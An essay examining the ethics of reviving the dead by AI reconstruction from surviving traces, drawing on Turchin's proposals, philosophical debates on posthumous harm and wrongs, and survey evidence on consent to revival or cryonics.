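# The Ethics of Reviving the Dead from the Traces They Left

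## What would it mean to revive someone from traces, and whom would it affect?

Revival from traces is a proposed way of bringing back people whose brains and bodies are gone. A future agent, most likely an AI system far more capable than any human, would gather the surviving information about a dead person and use it to make a conscious being modelled on them. The nineteenth-century Russian philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov already thought that humanity had a duty to bring its ancestors back. Alexey Turchin, whom the Mormon Transhumanist Association describes in *Alexei Turchin* as a Russian independent researcher working on existential risk and life extension, has proposed a detailed technical version of the idea.

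The proposal raises moral questions separate from the engineering. Would it wrong the dead person to make such a being without their permission? What would the makers owe that being? Does anyone have a reason, or even a duty, to do this for everyone who has ever lived?

As Turchin and Chernyakov acknowledge in *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, no one can currently revive a dead person. The paper tries to list every known route to resurrection that does not contradict current science, and sorts the routes by what each would require: preparation during life, an AI commanding the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy, or undiscovered physics. It places most revival from traces in the group that needs an AI with the energy of a star. The work comes from outside academic publishing (Nerdist, in *Dyson Sphere May Be the Key to Human Immortality*, described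 an earlier version as self-published). People dispute whether any of these routes will ever work, and philosophers dispute whether the result would be the person who died. An ethical analysis can proceed by asking what would follow under each answer.

Suppose a woman named Edith died in 1950, aged fifty-two. She left two hundred letters and a few dozen photographs. Her daughter, who was fifteen at the time, later had children and grandchildren. Nobody froze Edith's brain or asked her whether she would like to be revived.

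### What counts as a trace

A trace is anything that survives a person and from which someone could infer what that person was like. For people already dead, *Digital Immortality* (Turchin, 2018) lists DNA samples, interviews with friends and relatives, personal archives (including other people's), belongings and the home, and anything left on the internet. Edith left some of each except the last. Her bones could show what she ate and where she travelled. Her daughter's memories are also a source, though Turchin warns that relatives' recollections are biased even when they are the only source. He advises collecting such material within the first months and years after a death, a period that ended for Edith in the 1950s.

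Turchin has written a protocol for living people who want to prepare for their own revival. It combines passive recording with active self-description. The shortest version consists of having one's DNA tested, writing a memoir with drawings, recording important conversations, and archiving one's social-media data and papers. A longer version adds personality tests, unedited transcripts of one's stream of thought, interviews in which friends say what they remember, recordings of brain activity, and a novel or set of drawings showing an idealised self. Turchin ranks facts by whether they predict future behaviour, distinguish the person from others, and matter to anyone. The number of fingers a person has predicts well but fails the second criterion because almost everyone has the same number, and the unique shape of a fingernail fails the third because nobody cares about it. He recommends making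 works of art because they do well on all three.

Turchin estimates that a brain holds about 10<sup>16</sup> bytes of information, and that a person expresses about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes through speech and movement in seventy years, some five thousand times less. He concludes that nobody could recover a brain's full wiring from behaviour, so he aims to recover much less. He takes conscious memory to hold about one gigabyte, and guesses that ten megabytes of it would cover most of what is distinctive and valuable in a person. If Edith's letters average four hundred words, they total roughly half a megabyte, including small talk about the weather.

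Turchin estimates the odds of revival from six conditions: that personal identity survives copying, that it tolerates errors, that an AI appears, that it is superintelligent, that it is benevolent, and that it chooses to revive past people. He gives each an even chance and multiplies them to get one in 64, before allowing for lost data. This assumes the conditions are independent, which is doubtful, since a benevolent AI, for example, is presumably more likely to want to revive people. Turchin suspects the true chance is higher.

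### How the reconstruction would work

In *You Only Live Twice*, Turchin describes several methods, including one he calls model tweaking. The AI starts with a general model of a human mind and adjusts it until it fits the records. It sets the sex, implants memories, tests how the model behaves and corrects it again. Given Edith's files, it might have the model answer a letter from her sister, compare the answer with the one Edith sent, and change the model wherever the two differ. Turchin thinks this would be fairly simple with plenty of well-organised data, but he expects only a rough likeness, something like "a very advanced chat-bot".

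In direct extrapolation, the AI reads a person's writings in order and predicts what would come next, much as present language models continue a text, without using a model of the person's mind. For Edith, the AI would produce the letter she would have written in 1951. The method needs a great deal of recorded material, and it has no component corresponding to Edith's memory or temper that a builder could inspect or adjust.

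The remaining method suits people who left little behind, which includes most of the dead. The AI simulates the person's whole life. It starts with Edith's DNA and the known circumstances of her childhood, lets a simulated person develop from them, and corrects the simulation against known outcomes such as her marriage, her daughter's birth, and her surviving letters. If the simulated Edith reaches 1931 and writes something close to the real Edith's letter from that year, the builder has some evidence that the unrecorded parts of the simulation are also right.

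But simulating Edith's life also means partly simulating her parents, husband and neighbours, and Turchin argues that it would be more efficient to simulate everyone. The AI could then use a single fact, such as the existence of a tower in a town, to infer something about every mind in the town. Turchin calls the result a resurrectional simulation, a computer simulation of human history run to recover the minds of the people who lived in it.

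1. The AI collects all available data about the past, from written sources to DNA in old paper and furniture.
2. It runs history from known initial conditions and steers towards known events. Homer must write the *Iliad*.
3. When a simulated person dies, it records the state of that person's mind.
4. It places the recorded minds in a second simulation, an "afterlife" that may at first resemble what their religion led them to expect, and there it slowly teaches them where they are and upgrades their abilities.

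Turchin would have the simulation skip unbearable suffering, but this safeguard raises problems too. People who left almost no trace would appear as background characters with no minds to recover, or the AI would generate them at random.

The AI would also use random material to fill gaps in its reconstructions of people like Edith. If no record shows whom she loved at nineteen, it would pick someone at random. Turchin's remedy for the inaccuracy depends on there being many universes. On this view, a builder here who guesses wrongly about our Edith has correctly revived the Edith of another universe, while a builder elsewhere, making the same kind of guess, revives ours. He concedes that the other universes may not exist, in which case the family would get only someone similar to Edith.

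### Cryonics and griefbots

Cryonics, the practice of storing a body or brain at very low temperature after death, also aims at revival, but it preserves the brain itself. Turchin and Chernyakov rate it the most likely to work because it needs the fewest assumptions, and they rank reconstruction from traces second. The two methods become more alike if a later technician only scans the frozen brain and runs the result on a computer, since both then produce a computed mind. They still differ morally because people can sign a cryonics contract while alive, whereas someone could rebuild Edith from a box of letters without her ever having heard of the idea.

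A griefbot is a present-day AI system that imitates a particular dead person in conversation. Turchin and Chernyakov mention an early one, an app built from the message logs of Roman Mazurenko, an entrepreneur who died in 2015. They group it with memorial foundations, museums and statues as ways that something of a person continues in society. They also thought that such programs mostly produced nonsense, a judgement that is now outdated. In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) gave a large language model (the kind of system behind current chatbots) a book-length description of Turchin himself. By their own estimate, it got 70 per cent of facts about his life right and captured 20 per cent of his manner, but showed almost no original insight. The method also relies on a living subject to correct the model, which Edith cannot do. Turchin and Sitelew presume that the model lacks consciousness.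 Griefbots may affect the bereaved, but as far as their makers can tell, none of them is conscious.

### Rescue or birth

"The same person" can mean two things. Identical twins are the same in the sense of being very alike, but they are two people. Turchin separates likeness, which he calls informational identity, from the question of whether my copy would be me, which he calls observer identity. He offers two standards for likeness. Under the strict one, the copy differs from the original no more than a person changes during a night's sleep. Under the mild one, the difference is no greater than losing a year's memories. He admits that reconstruction from traces could meet only the mild standard. But no degree of likeness is enough by itself to establish that the copy would be me. Turchin suspects that, if there is no soul, a good enough copy is the person. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads,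 Faxes, and You*, argues that a mind could move to a computer only if it were an abstract object, like a book, which can have many copies, and that the leading theories of personal identity assume a mind is not an abstract object.

We can leave that dispute open and consider each possibility in turn. The same-person assumption is that the revived person, the being who wakes, is the original living again. Reviving Edith would then resemble a rescue, most like a doctor restarting an unconscious patient's heart, except that Edith has been dead for most of a century. The kitchen she remembers was her own, and if her daughter is still alive, the old woman at the bedside is her child. Revival would help or harm someone who already had wishes, promises and enemies, so a reviver has to ask, as a doctor would, whether she refused it, whether it is good for her, and who will look after her afterwards.

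Under the new-person assumption, the being who wakes is someone new who resembles Edith, and Edith stays dead. Her revivers have done something closer to having a child, because they have created a person with needs of her own whom they could not have consulted. Turchin himself suggests this reading to people who balk at the identity problem, describing the result as someone "closer to you than your child". Unlike an infant, however, the new person remembers a wedding that happened to somebody else and meets a woman past ninety who expects to be recognised. A happy life for the new person does not obviously benefit Edith, unless Edith had some interest in leaving such a successor.

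A third possibility is that the thing on the computer talks like Edith but feels nothing. In that case it has no welfare, nobody has been rescued or born, and "revival" is the wrong word. Its behaviour may not reveal whether it feels anything. Turchin illustrates the general problem with a number series. One can guess the rule behind 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, but a different rule might give the same numbers. Similarly, many inner workings might produce Edith's letters, some of them perhaps without any experience. Turchin replies that a superintelligent AI could build the mind from living neurons if it found that consciousness required them, but this would help only if the AI could find that out.

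### Whose claims can conflict

The first person affected is the original, Edith as she was up to 1950, with her privacy and whatever she wanted to happen after her death. The second is the revived person. Under the same-person assumption, the two are one woman, though her wishes on waking may differ from those she had at fifty-two. Under the new-person assumption, they are separate people, and the revived person's interest in living can conflict with the dead woman's interest in being left alone. If the result is not conscious, the revived person drops off the list of those affected, but everyone else stays on it.

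Surviving relatives hold many of the traces and may disagree about using them. One grandson may want his grandmother back, while another who has read her letters would rather burn them. Relatives also judge success by their own standards, which Turchin calls immortality-for-other, as opposed to immortality-for-me. He gives the example of a dead poet whose admirers want more poems, while the poet might prefer to study history, find out what happened to his family and drink in a bar. A reconstruction of Edith built entirely on her daughter's memories would pass every test the daughter could set, but it could still be wrong about most of what Edith never told her fifteen-year-old daughter.

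Whoever revives the dead has their own aims. Turchin and Chernyakov's list of possible "resurrectors" includes a friendly superintelligence that wants to bring everyone back for their own good, and an AI that recreates people only because it wants an accurate simulation of its past. The list also includes relatives, and the two writers expect that some would settle for a quick, partial version to replace the person missing from their own lives. The dead person is on the list too, but can only leave conditions, not carry them out.

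The last group is people who do not yet exist, and so have left no letters or photographs. The resources needed to bring back Edith could instead support somebody entirely new, who would be healthier and better suited to the world at that time. Turchin notes that this is a frequent objection to his scheme. Philosophers disagree about whether people who might never exist can have claims at all. Future agents will still have to choose how to use their resources, and in *Uploading* the philosopher David Chalmers thought it unclear whether they would want to reconstruct everyone who ever lived, or even everyone whose records survive.

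## Can the dead be harmed or wronged at all?

Edith counts as one of the people affected by a revival only if something done long after 1950 can matter to her. In *Posthumous Harm* (2026), a survey of the philosophical debate, Heathwood suspects that most people would say it cannot. Yet many of them would also think it wrong to bury a man who had asked for cremation, even if he left no family to upset. If the burial sets back his interests, it is a posthumous harm, meaning a harm caused by something that happens after his death. If it violates a duty people owed him, it wrongs him, whether or not it also leaves him worse off.

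### The Epicurean argument

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because we never meet it. While we exist, death has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. He was writing about death itself, but the reasoning extends to everything that happens afterwards. A harm needs a subject who suffers it, a time at which she suffers it, and a setback for her to suffer, and the dead seem to supply none of these. Slightly simplified from an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death*, the argument runs:

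1. An event harms a person only if it sets her back at some time, either before her death or after it.
2. A person does not exist after her death.
3. An event cannot set a person back at a time when she does not exist.
4. So no event after her death can harm her after her death (from 2 and 3).
5. An event cannot set a person back before it happens, because causes do not work backwards.
6. So no event after her death can harm her while she is alive (from 5).
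7. So no event after her death can harm her at all (from 1, 4 and 6).

The argument is valid, so anyone who believes in posthumous harm has to reject a premise. People who believe in an afterlife reject premise 2. Heathwood sets that possibility aside, because if the dead still exist somewhere, later events can harm them in the ordinary way and there is no puzzle.

Premise 3 should be read as requiring that a victim exist when the harm occurs, but not necessarily when someone does the harmful act. A company that dumps toxic waste near a house can harm a child who is born there two years later. A few philosophers reject even this requirement. Harriet Baber, for example, holds that events can be bad for people at times when they no longer exist. In 1977 Joel Feinberg suggested that a person's interests outlive her and suffer the harm in her place, but by 1984 he had dropped the idea because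 it treated each interest as "a little person in its own right". Most defenders of posthumous harm now accept premise 3 and reject premise 5.

### The victim is the living person

Feinberg later answered that the victim is the person as she was when alive. George Pitcher, who also published this answer in 1984, calls her the ante-mortem person. Hauskeller (2017) reconstructs Pitcher's reasoning in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*.

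Pitcher holds that an event harms someone when it is contrary to one of her more important desires or interests, whether or not she knows about it. If a father cares about his son and the son dies, the father suffers a misfortune at once, even if he hears of the death much later or never. Many people also care about what happens after they die, so an event after a person's death can defeat one of her interests. The victim is the person as she was when alive, so the harm doesn't require her to exist after death.

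Pitcher's main example is the philosopher George Berkeley, whose son William died at fourteen. Suppose William had a genetic condition that made his early death inevitable. Then throughout William's childhood, Berkeley had the misfortune of having a son who was going to die young, whether or not Berkeley knew it. If Berkeley had died first, he would still have had that misfortune while he was alive. Feinberg says a harm of this kind begins when the person acquires the interest that later events will defeat.

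Pitcher denies that William's death retroactively changes his father's life, although this sounds as though it does. If the world had ended under Ronald Reagan's successor, that would have made it true that Reagan, while in office, was the penultimate president, but nothing would have travelled back in time to alter him. Heathwood gives a more everyday example. Mia smokes a cigarette and announces that it is her last. Five years later she smokes another, which makes it true that the earlier one was not her last, without changing it. Desires about the future work in the same way. Whether a man's wish for cremation is frustrated depends on what the undertaker does. Pitcher and Feinberg can therefore agree that causes never work backwards. They deny that an event must causally affect a person to harm her.

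Hauskeller objects that if it is already true today that Barack Obama was the penultimate president, then nobody can ever succeed Donald Trump, and the future is fixed. Heathwood points out that a defender can drop the claim that such statements are already true. If statements about an open future are not yet true or false, a wish becomes frustrated only when the event that frustrates it happens. That view may have serious problems of its own, but it does not require backward causation.

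Hauskeller also objects that nobody's life would ever be finished. Suppose a philosopher's great book burns soon after his death, someone finds a copy two centuries later, and within another thousand years everyone has forgotten it. His life seems to turn bad, then good, then bad again. A defender who thinks the outcome was true all along can reply that only other people's knowledge of his life changed. Even so, people might have to wait a very long time for a final judgment of his life. A reviver could act centuries after a death, so on this account Edith's interests could be defeated for as long as her letters survived.

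### Four critics

Joan Callahan objected that if the harm of an unwanted burial falls within the dead man's lifetime, his negligent undertaker seems to be blameworthy years before doing anything. Raymond Belliotti replied that blame can begin with the act even when the harm comes earlier. This seems right, since we already accept that blame and harm can begin at different times. Someone who hides a time bomb, for example, is to blame before it injures anybody.

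James Stacey Taylor accepts that later events can make earlier statements true, as with Mia's cigarette, but thinks defenders still have to show that anyone can be harmed this way. Being the penultimate president, for example, would not in itself have hurt Reagan. Heathwood replies that defenders need only one further principle, that a person is harmed at any time when they have a frustrated desire. Both sides agree that the burial makes the man's earlier wish a frustrated one, so on this principle he was harmed while he lived.

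Christopher Belshaw would reject that principle. He thinks a person is harmed only if their internal condition is worse than it was or would otherwise have been. His example is a book you spent years writing, which fails after your death but might have done very well. "Either way, your experience is the same," he writes. Scarre (2013), in *The Vulnerability of the Dead*, answers that this assumes the point in dispute, that only experience counts. He imagines that King Priam dies content while the Greek fleet is still on its way to destroy Troy and kill his children. Scarre finds it hard to believe that all was well with Priam just because he died before the fleet arrived.

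But Scarre also gives a case that favours Belshaw. A painter he calls Vin Gough dies poor and miserable in a garret, sure that he has failed, and then becomes famous. The fame does not seem to have made his life go any better. Scarre argues that both experience and achievement contribute to how well a life goes, and that the painter's misery matters most in his case, as the ruin of Troy does in Priam's. If he is right, posthumous events can count, but perhaps for little compared with what a person lived through.

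Ernest Partridge wrote in 1981 that after death "no events can alter a moment of a person's life". Pitcher can agree, since he never claimed otherwise. Partridge's stronger objection, as the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) explains, is that thwarting a desire harms someone only if she still has the desire when it is thwarted, and the dead no longer desire anything.

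Derek Parfit's work on desire suggests a reply. Some desires depend on our continuing to have them. For example, I want to go for a walk this evening only if I still want to when evening comes. But nobody wants to be cremated only if they still want it when the time comes, so death does not cancel that wish.

This reply seems to prove too much. Richard Brandt described how his son, at six, wanted to ride a roller coaster on his own fiftieth birthday. Heathwood supposes that the boy insists he wants the ride even if he no longer wants it at fifty. If the man has lost the desire by then and stays at home, it is hard to believe that this harms him. The dead man, unlike him, never changed his mind, but that difference does not seem to matter. It would still seem reasonable to ignore the boy's wish if the man had lost it through a blow to the head.

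Another possible answer is that missing the ride does harm him, but in the past, and that people rightly care less about past harms. Parfit noticed that a patient would rather learn that he had ten hours of pain yesterday than that he faces one hour tomorrow. If this answer applied to the dead, however, everyone might be entitled to ignore posthumous harm, because on Pitcher's account all of it lies in the past. Heathwood replies that other people may not be entitled to share the patient's bias, and that past harms may still matter somewhat. The objection about past desires is the strongest. Heathwood does not think backward causation is a serious problem, but ends up unsure whether posthumous harm is real.

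### What the theories of welfare imply

Much of this disagreement comes from disagreement about what makes a life go well. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain are good or bad for people in themselves. The dead feel neither, so hedonism rules out posthumous harm. It also rules out unfelt harms to the living. Thomas Nagel imagined a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back without his ever suffering as a result. A consistent hedonist has to say that this is no misfortune for him. Most people disagree, and Feinberg built on their reaction by arguing that if the living can be harmed without knowing it, it is unclear why the dead cannot be. Partridge preferred to accept that neither is harmed in such cases.

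On a desire theory, frustrated desires are bad for people whether or not they find out, so burying a man who wanted cremation would harm him. But some desires are too remote from a person's life to count. Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger, hoping strongly for his recovery and never seeing him again. If the stranger recovers, it is implausible that this makes Parfit's life better. Desire theorists can respond by counting only desires about one's own life, and a wish not to be revived would easily qualify. Mark Overvold went further and limited the theory to desires for events that can happen only while the person exists, which rules out posthumous harm.

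Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people regardless of what they feel or want. If false belief is on the list of bad things, a film star who dies expecting a friend to win an Oscar next year has one more bad thing in his life if the friend loses. Barbara Baum Levenbook puts degradation on the list. Sexually abusing a woman in a coma degrades her even though she feels nothing, and Levenbook argues that abusing a corpse likewise degrades and harms the person whose corpse it is. Her view avoids the problem of lapsed desires, but it makes the harm harder to date. If the victim never cared about such treatment, the harm can't be dated to a time in her life when she did.

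In *Does AI-Resurrection Harm the Dead?*, Burkett (2026) applies hedonism and desire theory to an AI imitation of the actor Val Kilmer. Kilmer won a part in *As Deep as the Grave* five years before he died in 2025, but he was too ill to shoot any of it, and the film-makers used generative AI to put him on screen. The director says that Kilmer's family told him how much Kilmer had wanted to take part, and Kilmer's daughter says that he welcomed new technology. Hedonism implies that the imitation cannot harm him. Burkett thinks a desire theorist should also conclude that it does not harm Kilmer, because he would have wanted it, but that it would harm an actor who had objected. The evidence of Kilmer's wishes comes from people involved in the film or close to him, and wanting to act in a film is not quite the same as wanting to be imitated in it by software.

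Burkett then raises a difficulty for the desire theorist. If a man wants cremation all his life but switches to burial in his last five minutes, it is unclear which wish counts. Some philosophers avoid such puzzles by counting only the desires a person has when the event happens. On this view a dead actor's objection does not count, since he no longer has it, and Burkett concludes that anyone who still objects to such films must find another reason.

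### Wrongs without harm

People can wrong someone without making her worse off. Suppose a man promises a dying friend that he will look after her children. After she dies he does nothing, but a generous aunt happens to take them in and they thrive. If the mother wanted only for her children to do well, she got what she wanted, but the man still wronged her by breaking his promise.

Hauskeller, who denies posthumous harm, accepts posthumous wrongs. He compares wronging someone to remembering her, which we can do when she is absent or dead, and harming someone to kicking her, which we cannot. He adds that a thief can wrong his victim even if the theft happens to benefit him. There can also be harm without wrong. Walter Ott complains in *Are There Duties To The Dead* (Philosophy Now) that, under Pitcher's definition of harm, a teacher could not mark fairly without harming someone. Even if a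 fair but low mark harms a student, the teacher has not wronged her.

The problem of the missing subject arises here too. Taylor, who thinks the dead can be neither harmed nor wronged, accepts that the man acts wrongly in a way that refers to his dead friend, but denies that he wrongs her. Scarre answers as Pitcher did, by identifying the victim as the living woman who received the promise. This answer is easier to accept for wrongs than for harms, because the man can break his promise without anything happening to her, and she existed when he made it.

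Partridge argued that ignoring a dead person's will is wrong because the living need wills to be honoured. Alfred Nobel endowed his prizes because he expected later people to honour his will. If people ignored wills on the grounds that the dead cannot be harmed, nobody could rely on making one. But the argument depends on people having wills of their own to protect. A society able to revive its members, or an AI that did not expect to die, might need the practice much less.

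Part of Levenbook's (2013) case for posthumous harm, in *Welfare and Harm After Death*, rests on rights rather than on what later people stand to gain. She argues that a living person's right determines which behaviour by others would satisfy it and which would violate it, and that some of this behaviour may come after the person's death. If a woman has a right that her sister burn certain letters, the sister violates it by keeping them after the woman's death, unless something with moral weight has overridden the right in the meantime. It does not matter that the woman no longer wants anything, because she acquired the right while she was alive. Levenbook leaves open when the harm occurs. Applying her argument to reconstruction would still require showing that people have a right not to be reconstructed.

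### An original who asked to stay dead

In another version of Edith's case, otherwise the same, she read a magazine story shortly before she died about scientists who revive the dead. She wrote to her sister asking that nobody ever bring her back, and her sister wrote back with a promise. Decades later, a reviver finds both letters.

If the revived person is the same person who died, the Epicurean argument no longer rules out harm by the reviver. Its second premise, that a person does not exist after her death, is false of anyone who comes back. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes something that has died as dead at all later times except while it has regained the capacity for life. Edith did not exist in 1990, but she does when she wakes, and she can then feel pain. Epicurus held that everything good and bad lies in sensation, so even he would have to agree that the reviver can harm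 her.

Whether the revival harms her depends on the theory of welfare. For a hedonist, her refusal matters only as evidence about how she will feel. If her new life contains much more pleasure than pain, the reviver has benefited her, even if she refused in writing.

For a desire theorist, her refusal matters in itself, even on the strict version of the theory that counts only the desires a person has at the time of the event. An accurate reconstruction restores what she wanted in 1950, including the wish not to wake, so at her first conscious moment she has a strong desire that the reviver has already frustrated. If she is glad to be alive after a month with her daughter, she resembles the man who no longer cares about roller coasters, and her old wish gives her little reason to complain about her welfare. An objective-list theorist could count the time with her daughter as good for her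 even if she had never come to like it, and might also count the loss of control over her own life as bad.

Edith's gratitude would not settle whether the reviver had wronged her. A doctor who resuscitates a patient against a clear written refusal may have failed in his duty to the patient, even if the patient is later thankful. Edith's reasons for refusing also matter. If she expected to wake alone and in pain, the reviver might know that she was mistaken. If she thought that a life ought to end, better conditions would not remove her objection. Rules about consent would have to specify how far a reviver may act on guesses about a dead person's reasons.

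Under the new-person assumption, Edith stays dead and the Epicurean argument applies to her in full. Any harm to her must be posthumous, and hedonists, Taylor and the stricter desire theorists would say there is none. Pitcher and Feinberg allow for posthumous harm, but whether Edith suffered it depends on exactly what she wanted. If she wanted never to live again, she got her wish, because the woman who wakes is somebody else. If she also wanted nobody to build a likeness of her from her letters or to take her place with her daughter, the reviver has defeated that interest, and on Pitcher's account she was worse off in 1950 because of it. One sentence in a letter may not show which she meant. The sister's promise is ambiguous in the same way. If the sister had handed over the letters to be used for the likeness, she could have claimed that nobody had brought Edith back, though Edith would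 probably have felt betrayed.

The woman who wakes may also feel betrayed. She seems to remember writing the refusal, but under this assumption it isn't hers, because another woman wrote it about that woman's own future. She still has a copy of the desire behind it. On a desire theory, she is harmed because that desire is already frustrated when she wakes, whether or not Edith is harmed too. The reviver could prevent this by leaving the refusal out of the reconstruction, but that would make her less like Edith.

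## Can anyone be revived without having agreed to it?

Edith's letter to her sister gave a reviver something to interpret, but in the first version of her case she left no instructions, like nearly everyone who has died. Permission could still take one of three forms. Explicit consent is permission the person gave while alive. Presumed consent treats anyone who did not object as having given permission. Hypothetical consent is the permission the person would have given if someone had explained revival and asked.

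### Permission given in advance

To give explicit consent, a person must understand roughly what she is agreeing to, be free to refuse, and agree. The best argument for insisting on it is that the life is hers. A reviver without her permission may have to guess what she wanted, and may simply be serving the people who miss her.

De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent* (2024) summarises an experiment in which Masaki Iwasaki, a legal scholar at Seoul National University, tested how much consent matters to the public. In August 2023 he recruited 222 American adults online, excluding anyone who failed a comprehension check. They read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her friends are thinking of paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android" from her texts, recordings and pictures, but they don't know what she would have thought of it. At this point 11 per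 cent of participants called the plan acceptable and 77 per cent unacceptable.

Iwasaki then told about half of them, chosen at random, that Catherine had agreed to such a thing while alive, and told the rest that she had opposed it. Acceptance rose to 58 per cent in the first group and fell to 3 per cent in the second. Relative to her objection, her agreement raised ratings by 2.1 points on a five-point scale. The difference was 2.6 points among people who had first called the plan unacceptable, so many of them had apparently objected to the lack of permission.

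The experiment had no control group that was told nothing about whether Catherine had agreed, so it measures the difference between consent and refusal better than the effect of either alone. A quarter of the participants who knew she had agreed still called the plan unacceptable. The android is a kind of griefbot, and nobody in the story is revived. People might judge differently if Catherine herself stood to gain or lose a life.

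Even signed permission can leave undecided how a revival will be carried out and by whom. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026) describes Michael Bommer, who authorised the company Eternos to make an AI representation of him. Its later operation depended on his wife, the company and the software, all of which could change after his death. Someone who agrees today to a revival in 2150 knows even less about who will carry it out. *Interest in biostasis much more than you wanted to know* reports that about half the respondents to a cryonics survey worried about waking in a bad condition. A useful consent form would therefore state conditions, such as how accurate the reconstruction must be, who may attempt it, and whether the revived person can end the new life.

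If the revived person is a new person, the dead person's signed consent covers less. Edith could have given permission for someone to use her letters and likeness, but she could not have agreed to a life on behalf of the woman who would live it.

### When silence counts as agreement

Some countries presume that the dead were willing to donate their organs unless they had registered an objection. People usually defend this rule by saying that a transplant can save a life, the dead no longer need their organs, and objecting is easy. A similar rule for griefbots would permit them unless the person had left a "do not bot me" clause. *Beloved Afterlives* reports that Harbinja and colleagues proposed this clause.

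An opt-out rule works only if people who object are likely to say so. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 would accept revival and 40 would refuse. If 32 of the 40 refusers sign a well-publicised register, 68 people remain silent, and 60 of them, or 88 per cent, would accept. Their silence is fairly good evidence of willingness. But if nobody has heard of revival, all 100 are silent, and a reviver learns nothing from their silence. Edith's silence in 1950 is uninformative for the same reason, and so is a Roman farmer's.

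In his analysis of default rules, Iwasaki assumes that stating a wish takes some effort. Under an opt-in rule, only people who expect the benefit to outweigh that effort will sign up, and under an opt-out rule, only those who expect the harm to outweigh it will object. The default therefore decides the outcome for people who care too little to act. The long dead, however, had no way to opt in or out, no matter how much they cared. An opt-in rule would leave all of them dead, and an opt-out rule would revive all of them, including those who would have hated it.

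Thau (2020) asks whether governments should subsidise cryonics, encourage it, or even make it compulsory. The living could at least hear about such a policy and protest. Freezing, unlike revival, also keeps the choice open. A society could sensibly presume that people don't mind having their letters archived, if their privacy is respected, without presuming that they want to be revived.

### What she would have said

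Hypothetical consent is the only form of permission available for people who could not have imagined revival, and it is appealing because it depends on their own values. Doctors reason similarly when an unconscious patient arrives after an accident. They operate because the patient would almost certainly agree, nobody can ask him, and he will die if they wait.

If the revived person is the original, the comparison partly holds. Nobody can ask Edith either, and she may get her life back. But a dead woman is not deteriorating as an injured man is, so a reviver who has secured her traces has time to look for better evidence. The accident patient will also return to his own house and job, while Edith would wake in a world where almost everyone she knew had died. Her willingness to have an operation in 1950 would be weak evidence that she wanted that.

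A dying patient who refuses resuscitation in advance has usually pictured a few more weeks of illness, so the refusal does not obviously cover waking in good health a century later. But a valid refusal requires less understanding than valid consent does. A competent patient may turn down surgery without having studied it, whereas a patient who signs a consent form without understanding it has not really consented. So one vague sentence from Edith against revival could bind a reviver, even if an equally vague sentence in favour would not be enough to permit it.

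If a reconstruction would be a new person, a closer comparison is posthumous reproduction, in which a clinic uses a dead person's stored sperm, eggs or embryos to start a pregnancy. Suppose a man stored sperm before cancer treatment and then died. His widow may be sure that he wanted a child, but storing sperm shows only that he hoped to be a father while he was alive. Even his explicit permission would cover only the use of his sperm, since he cannot consent for the child. The argument for requiring permission looks stronger in Edith's case, because a reconstruction would take over her memories, perhaps including things she had chosen to tell nobody, whereas a child conceived from stored sperm forms its own.

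The main difficulty with hypothetical consent is deciding how much to tell the imagined Edith before asking her. If the explanation is short, she may refuse something she hasn't understood. An explanation long enough for her to understand may have to include decades of history and perhaps some arguments about her religion, and by the end her answer may depend as much on the teaching as on her. Two fair explanations could lead to opposite answers, in which case there may be no fact about what she would have said, however good the reviver's model of her is. The problem is worse for someone who lived three thousand years ago. For a child who died at two, it is hard to see what the question means, and a reviver could only ask what would be good for the child, which is no longer a matter of consent.

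### How many people would want it?

Surveys cannot reach the dead, but they give some idea of how living people would answer. The largest one available here concerns cryonics. *The promise of scientific immortality* (Waite and Spencer, 2022) analyses a YouGov survey of 5,153 UK adults from May and June 2021. Only 13 per cent said they would like to be frozen after death and revived centuries later, and about 77 per cent disagreed. More people, 19 per cent, wanted to live forever if scientists could arrange it, but 60 per cent did not. Freezing was rejected by 81 per cent of those who definitely believed in life after death and 80 per cent of those who definitely did not, so it is not safe to assume that only the more religious people of the past would have refused.

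Some of these people may have been rejecting a procedure they expected to fail. In YouGov's *One in eight Britons are willing to be cryogenically frozen* (2018), 48 per cent of those who thought that people already frozen would one day revive were willing to be frozen too, compared with 6 per cent of those who thought the technology had not worked yet. Believing in revival may have made people more willing, or people who liked the idea may have been more ready to believe in it. If a reviver had shown that the method worked, many more people might accept than the headline figure suggests.

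Surveys by people connected with the field find somewhat more interest. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) found that 20 per cent of 1,487 respondents were interested in signing up, though only 6 per cent had decided to. *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar 20 per cent among 249 Swiss adults. In the same survey 87 per cent supported people's right to choose the procedure, which does not amount to support for reviving people who never chose it.

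When Iwasaki asked his participants to imagine themselves as Catherine, 28 per cent would have agreed to a digital version of themselves and 59 per cent would not. Only 17 per cent would have agreed if they were her parents. He tentatively concludes that the law should require people to opt in.

Some evidence also suggests that people would accept revival. Kirkey (2026), in *Doctors say there is a 25% chance a frozen brain or body*, quotes researchers who say about 70 per cent of terminally ill patients have a strong will to live. But those patients want more time in the lives they already have, among people they know.

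### Which mistake is worse?

Majority opinion does not settle what the default should be, because the two possible mistakes may differ in seriousness. Suppose again that 60 in 100 unasked people would accept revival and 40 would refuse, and that the reviver cannot tell who is who. Reviving everyone produces 40 unwanted revivals. Reviving no one denies 60 people something they would have welcomed. If an unwanted revival has a badness of *U* and a denied one a badness of *D*, then reviving everyone is the better error only if

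40*U* < 60*D*, or *U* < 1.5*D*.

If three people would accept revival for every two who would refuse it, reviving everyone is better than reviving no one only if an unwanted revival is less than one and a half times as bad as denying revival to someone who would accept it. In general, the limit is the number who would accept divided by the number who would refuse. It is a little under a half using Iwasaki's figures, and about a sixth using the British figures on freezing.

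People will disagree about *U* and *D*. Someone who is denied revival misses an entire further life, which may be an enormous loss, but she will never know about it, while someone revived against her wishes has to live with the result. Some would also reject the sum altogether, arguing that nobody has the right to wake 40 people because 60 others wish to live.

The calculation also assumes that the revived person is the same person who died. If the revived person is someone new, the 60 who would have accepted stay dead under either policy. At most they lose the satisfaction of leaving a successor, so *D* is small for most of them. Any serious objection to unwanted copies outweighs it.

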